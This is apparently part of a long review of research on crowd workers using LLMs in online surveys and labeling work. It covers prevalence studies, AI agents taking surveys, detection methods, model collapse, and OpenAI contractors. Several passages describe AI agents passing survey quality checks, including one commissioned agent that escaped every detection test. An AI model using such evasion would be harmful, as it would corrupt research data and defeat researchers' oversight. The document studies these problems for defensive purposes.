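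Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific participants whether they had ever used an LLM to answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. That figure is a share of people, not of answers. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% used LLMs very frequently.

The 45% figure comes from a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues. Their 2025 preprint described "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but the preprint's account of the pilot and the version published in 2026 both give 45% as the share of participants who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open-ended question. Many responses did look LLM-written, but copying or pasting alone is weak evidence of LLM use, so 45% is better read as an upper limit. The share fell to 4.7% in the main study. Rilla and colleagues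 had added both bot checks and a copy-paste block, so the drop can't be attributed to any one measure.

The most direct and most recent evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). For this study, 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their ChatGPT histories and Prolific records. The researchers looked for chats that took place during a Prolific study and used an LLM to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer. The LLM's judgments matched a human annotator's on 88% of a sample of 100 submissions. Between December 2022 and February 2026, participants got help from ChatGPT on 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.0%), with no detectable rise over time.

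The 1% figure is compatible with a third of workers using an LLM to summarize a medical abstract, because it averages over more than 127,000 studies, including many that offered little reason to consult ChatGPT, and over submissions that people abandoned or never qualified to finish. It may also be too low, because three-quarters of the donors regularly used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. However, weekly ChatGPT users probably use it more than the average worker does, which could push the figure up.

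The rate is very different when counted by person instead of by submission: 68% of the donors had used ChatGPT on at least one Prolific study. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers in July 2026, only 11.3% admitted ever having used AI on a study. A second method, in which people reported how many statements on a list were true but not which ones, gave an estimate of 14.2%.

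These figures are hard to reconcile. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly, so if they behaved like the donors, at least 43% would have used it on a study. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use it at least once, and a single query among so many studies is easy to forget.

Twenty-one donors, 5% of the total, made 64% of the LLM-assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate falls from 1.0% to 0.4%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a platform could prevent more LLM use by identifying repeat users across studies than individual researchers can by asking workers not to use LLMs.

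Workers also had little to lose by ignoring a ban. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 AI-assisted submissions to studies whose visible instructions prohibited AI. The researchers running those studies decided whether to pay for 60 of the submissions, and they paid for all 60. These figures don't show how often bans fail, because the histories rarely included a study's rules and don't cover people who obeyed them.

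### The dispute over agents

A separate concern is that agents may be taking surveys without a person's involvement. The political scientist Sean Westwood warned about this in 2025, citing an agent that passed standard survey quality checks. Gordon replied in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that people's use of LLMs is "real, relatively common", but that the threat from autonomous agents is "largely imagined".

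Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, is lead author of the company's own study of the problem, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 separate samples from ten platforms. They detected likely agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in 1% or fewer of responses on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a rate below 1% in 12 of the 13 samples.

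Even the responses flagged on MTurk may not have come from LLMs. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of the simple scripted bots that have troubled surveys for decades. When the researchers gave the survey to LLM agents, the agents outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The study also found signs of people using LLMs for open-ended or difficult questions, so its low figures do not contradict the estimates of LLM use by human participants.

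Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. Retraction Watch reports the objections that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders cannot verify the result because the company has not released its detection tool to them. The stake is evident in Bradley (2026), *The AI agent debate in online research*, a letter in which Prolific's chief executive cites the findings and also advertises the company's detection tools and a guarantee to refund twice the cost of any response from an AI agent.

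The closed tool is the more serious problem. In Prolific's tests, it caught all 125 surveys completed by five agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. This is good evidence that the tool detects those five agents, but the tests don't establish how many other agents it would miss, and any it missed would also be absent from the prevalence figures. Gordon has invited Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including Gordon, complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code.

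Gordon also co-authored the EPFL study, as did David Rothschild of Microsoft Research, who has advised Prolific. The commercial interest is less of a concern in that study, because its estimate that a third of Prolific's workers used LLMs made the company look bad.

An academic study with public data and materials, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), partly answers the question. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely failed. On Prolific, 6.0% of 200 respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the in-person group, a difference that was not statistically significant. On MTurk, where the researchers used the recruiting service CloudResearch, 41% failed at least one.

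These results support Prolific's claim to have few agents and confirm that MTurk is much worse. They give less support to the claim that agents are rare almost everywhere else, since failure rates on the other five platforms ranged from 8.6% to 19.6%. However, people who looked up or pasted answers could also fail, so these rates do not measure how many participants were agents.

Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an AI agent from an expert who knew all their tests, and it escaped detection every time. Running it cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1, so using it would have lost money. That deterrent could disappear as AI gets cheaper, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. MTurk is becoming less relevant to new studies because it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

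### A larger trial without results yet

The planned experiment by Kuruvila and colleagues on pay, prevention tools and sanctions could resolve some of the questions left open by the small groups in Xu and Malkin's study. Half of its roughly 3,000 Prolific participants will encounter the prevention tools, so the groups with and without them will each have about 1,500 people, compared with 50 in Xu and Malkin's study. If 8% of people without the tools used an LLM, a trial of that size could reliably detect a drop of about 2.5 percentage points.

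Participants will solve probability problems, answer opinion questions, label data and write an open-ended summary, so the trial should also show how much LLM use depends on the task. Kuruvila and colleagues plan to detect LLM use by combining behavioral records, text detection and self-reports. The trial is registered to end on 31 December 2026, and its registry entry, last updated in May, lists no results.

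## What LLM use does to human-data pipelines

In a human-data pipeline, researchers or companies collect people's answers, labels or ratings, check them, and use them for analysis or to train a model. Whether LLM use harms such a pipeline depends partly on how LLM answers differ from people's. The EPFL group measured two such differences in its July 2023 summaries.

### Better summaries, but more alike

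The first measure was homogeneity, the average overlap between pairs of summaries of the same abstract. Veselovsky and colleagues sorted the summaries of each abstract by the classifier's label, LLM or human, and compared every summary with the others in its group. Their overlap score, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. Take two invented sentences:

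- The vaccine did not raise the risk of autism.
- Vaccinated children did not have a higher risk of autism.

The longest shared sequence is "did not risk of autism", which has five words. The usual form of the score doubles that number and divides it by the combined length of the sentences, nine words plus ten:

2 × 5 / (9 + 10) = 0.53, or 53%

The score depends only on wording. "Immunized toddlers were no likelier to become autistic" makes much the same point as the first sentence, but the pair would score zero because they share no words.

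LLM-labeled summaries had a homogeneity of 45.6% (95% interval 43.2–48.2%), compared with 27.1% (26.8–27.4%) for human-labeled ones. For the journal version, Veselovsky and colleagues added BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning. The LLM-labeled summaries were also more alike by this measure, scoring 91.4 against 87.4.

Part of this gap may come from how the summaries were sorted, because the classifier had learned to recognize ChatGPT's style and was therefore likely to flag summaries that resembled one another. Copying from the abstract probably doesn't explain the gap. In the first study, the human-labeled summaries contained more copied text, and copying from the same source makes summaries more similar.

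The second measure was keyword retention. The researchers marked the essential terms in each abstract for the participants, treatment and outcomes, then counted how many appeared in each summary. LLM-labeled summaries kept 40.1% of these terms, and human-labeled ones kept 31.2%. The result was similar when they identified LLM users by the workers' own admission or by the high-precision heuristics. In the 2019 study that supplied the task, keyword retention closely tracked people's ratings of quality.

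An LLM's summary may be more informative, but if 45 people all use an LLM to summarize the same abstract, their summaries lose much of the variation that made it worth asking 45 people.

### Does a ban on AI lower quality?

The direct request not to use AI reduced keyword retention by 5.8% (*p* = 0.003), and Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that prevention can lower the quality of responses. The reduction was the only significant result among twelve comparisons (two requests and two hurdles, each tested on three text measures). It remains significant after a Bonferroni correction (12 × 0.003 = 0.036).

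The loss of LLM-written summaries can't explain the drop in keyword retention. The direct request lowered estimated LLM use by about 6 percentage points, and LLM-labeled summaries kept about 9 points more keywords, so the change in the mix would lower retention by only 0.06 × 9, or about half a point. In the preprint, Veselovsky and colleagues also report a 6.2% drop among human-labeled summaries alone, so people who wrote their own summaries apparently wrote them differently after the request.

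The researchers suspect that these workers copied less from the abstract. They acknowledge that keyword retention rewards copying, because rewording a sentence can remove a marked term without losing the fact. If "537,303 children" is a marked phrase, a worker who writes "over half a million children" loses credit for a good paraphrase.

This explanation is plausible, but one result counts against it. Telling workers to use their own words, as the indirect request did, should discourage copying at least as much as a ban on ChatGPT, yet it had no significant effect on keyword retention. A better test would be whether the direct request had a smaller effect on workers who could not paste text from the abstract. The group did not report that comparison, but it released the data needed to make it.

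People in the experiment who were told not to use AI kept fewer of the marked terms, but that does not show their summaries were worse. Summaries in people's own words may be better data for a study of how people summarize, even if they drop a few terms.

### Two questions for researchers

Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether a planned study's data must represent human behavior, preferences or opinions and, if so, whether it must capture how much people differ. LLM use does the most damage when both answers are yes, because LLM responses differ from people's and vary less. In that case, they recommend asking workers not to use LLMs and adding hurdles that make LLMs harder to use, then updating the hurdles as the models become more capable.

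If the first answer is no, LLM use may be harmless or even useful, which is one reason the group doesn't equate it with cheating. Another is that the distinction between human and synthetic text is becoming less clear as LLMs become part of ordinary writing. The researchers ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic, and they expect views on what is acceptable to change.

A study that needs only an average is less affected by the loss of variety, but LLM answers still shift that average if they lean in one direction, as they do on climate change.

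### Training models on model-written text

Companies also use human data to train AI models, and the EPFL group warns that LLM-written responses could make those models worse. It cites research on model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually become less representative of the original human data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trace the problem mainly to sampling. If a phrase appears in one of every 10,000 human texts and a model learns that rate exactly, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) that the phrase appears in none of 1,000 texts the model generates. A new model trained only on those texts would probably have no examples of it. Rare material disappears first, and each generation of models can lose more.

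Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models got worse at predicting real text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reply that the most alarming results assume each generation's data replaces all earlier data. They argue that in reality, synthetic text joins the existing human text. *Position* also identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, so researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse.

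*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows the difference mathematically for a chain of simple linear models, each fitted to data that earlier ones generated. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same error *c*, so the total after *n* rounds is *cn* and grows without limit. If the data accumulates, each new round makes up a smaller share of the total and adds less error:

*c*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < 1.65*c*

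A limit on error doesn't rule out all harm. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. That result is consistent with a limit on error, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

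The usual remedies are to keep the human data and to filter out synthetic text, and both require knowing which text is human-written. Undisclosed LLM use in crowd work is a particular problem because the buyer stores the text as human-written. None of these studies trained a model on contaminated crowd work, so they don't show how much damage it would do.

### Contractors who train OpenAI's models

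OpenAI relies on contractors for tasks such as rating and critiquing ChatGPT's answers, and some of them have used AI for this work. Cox (2026) reported this in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, those projects can include more than 10,000 people.

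The rules forbid contractors to use AI for this work. Contractors who review others' work may not use Grammarly or AI translation either. Mercor, a company that hired two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects and that it immediately removes contractors once it confirms they have done so. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

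The instructions also tell reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They are not allowed to tell a contractor what raised their suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

Avoiding detectors is sensible because GPTZero missed many ChatGPT summaries in the EPFL group's MTurk study. But a reviewer's impression also has an unknown error rate, and contractors can't easily contest evidence they don't know about.

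The article shows that undisclosed AI use occurs in paid training work despite a ban and the threat of dismissal, but not how common it is. One contractor said "tons" had been caught among thousands, but nobody gave a count, and counting dismissals would miss anyone who wasn't caught.

Workers can also spoil this kind of data without using AI, in ways that a check for AI-written text would not catch. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

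### Checking answers that contain no prose

Much training work consists of choosing between two chatbot answers or labeling a comment as toxic, so it produces no text for a classifier to check for LLM use. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers match those of others. Ordinary peer prediction fails when many workers consult the same LLM, because their answers then match. The new method gives credit only for agreement beyond what an LLM's own answers predict.

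The researcher first has an LLM answer the questions, then groups the questions by the LLM's answer. Within each group, the researcher measures how often a worker agrees with a peer on the same question, then subtracts how often the worker's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to another question drawn at random from the group.

Suppose an LLM labels ten comments "not toxic", but two attentive workers both think the same two are toxic. The two workers agree on every comment, and their answers would match 68% of the time if paired at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so each scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A third worker, who copies the LLM, matches an attentive worker 80% of the time both on the same comments and at random, and so scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Two workers who both copy the LLM match 100% of the time in both cases, so they also score zero.

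An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so copying may still earn some credit. The method mainly requires that, after accounting for the researcher's LLM answers, two attentive workers still share more information than either two copiers or a copier and an attentive worker. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition generally held when the researcher and the copiers used the same model, but it can fail when they use different ones. If the researcher doesn't know which model workers are using, the proposed solution is to score each worker against several models and keep the lowest score.

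The researchers tested the method by replacing some workers in existing datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, the method had an 85% chance of ranking a real worker above a cheater, compared with 70% for the best alternatives. On three sets of toxicity-related labels, it beat the alternatives by only one or two points.

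These cheaters used simple strategies, and the condition does not protect against someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the LLM's answer. The method also assumes that human judgment is the standard, as it is for personal preferences. If LLMs become much better than people at a task, agreement between people that the LLM's answers don't explain could reflect shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

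### When people review an LLM's labels

Some projects openly show annotators an LLM's suggestions and have them accept or correct each one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators recruited on Prolific. In the main experiment, the annotators assigned themes to 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

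Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. This share rose to between 81% and 87% when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the page presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. The suggestions also changed the study's results. The crowd applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with text suggestions.

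The shift also raised GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.47 against the unassisted crowd's labels to 0.79 against those of the crowd that had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. A model developer who treated the assisted labels as independent human judgments would greatly overestimate how well the model agrees with people.

The unassisted labels were an imperfect standard, since the task was subjective and annotators often disagreed. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had missed, but the higher score can't show that, because GPT-4 had influenced the answers used to grade it.

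The suggestions also didn't save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators felt more confident with help and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as before. Agreement among them also rose, so neither agreement nor comprehension checks, two common measures of data quality, would have revealed the problem.

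Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows that a person can review every label and still leave the data much closer to the LLM's own labels. They gave the LLM's suggestions to everyone, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when workers consult an LLM on their own initiative.

### What researchers do about it

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed LLM use in their data. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had noticed it. Some researchers may not have looked, and those worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond, so these figures don't measure how many workers use LLMs.

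Of the 44, 41 had expected LLM use, and 31 of those took precautions. Besides warnings and copy-paste blocks, they used attention checks (61%) and CAPTCHAs (19%), which are puzzles meant to block bots. The other ten did nothing, and half of them were unsure what to do.

Like the reviewers on OpenAI's projects, most of the 44 relied on style and speed to spot LLM use, and only five used automated detectors. They handled the suspect data in different ways, and some used more than one:

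| Response | Researchers (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Excluded the suspect answers | 25 |
| Kept them with a label | 12 |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 11 |
| Kept them without special treatment | 6 |

Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, the same number blocked workers, and thirteen took no action against anyone. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to disclose how they filtered their data and to compare results with and without the suspect answers, since any filter will remove some honest work and miss some LLM text.

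Of the 120 researchers who described when LLM use is acceptable, only 14 said never. Sixty-one would accept it for some purposes, most often polishing grammar, and 40 would allow it freely in suitable studies, mainly studies of LLM use itself. A researcher who allows polishing but not drafting can't rely on a detector to enforce that rule, because detectors do poorly on human answers that an LLM has revised. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving workers examples of permitted and forbidden uses, and asking them to report which tool they used and how much it contributed.
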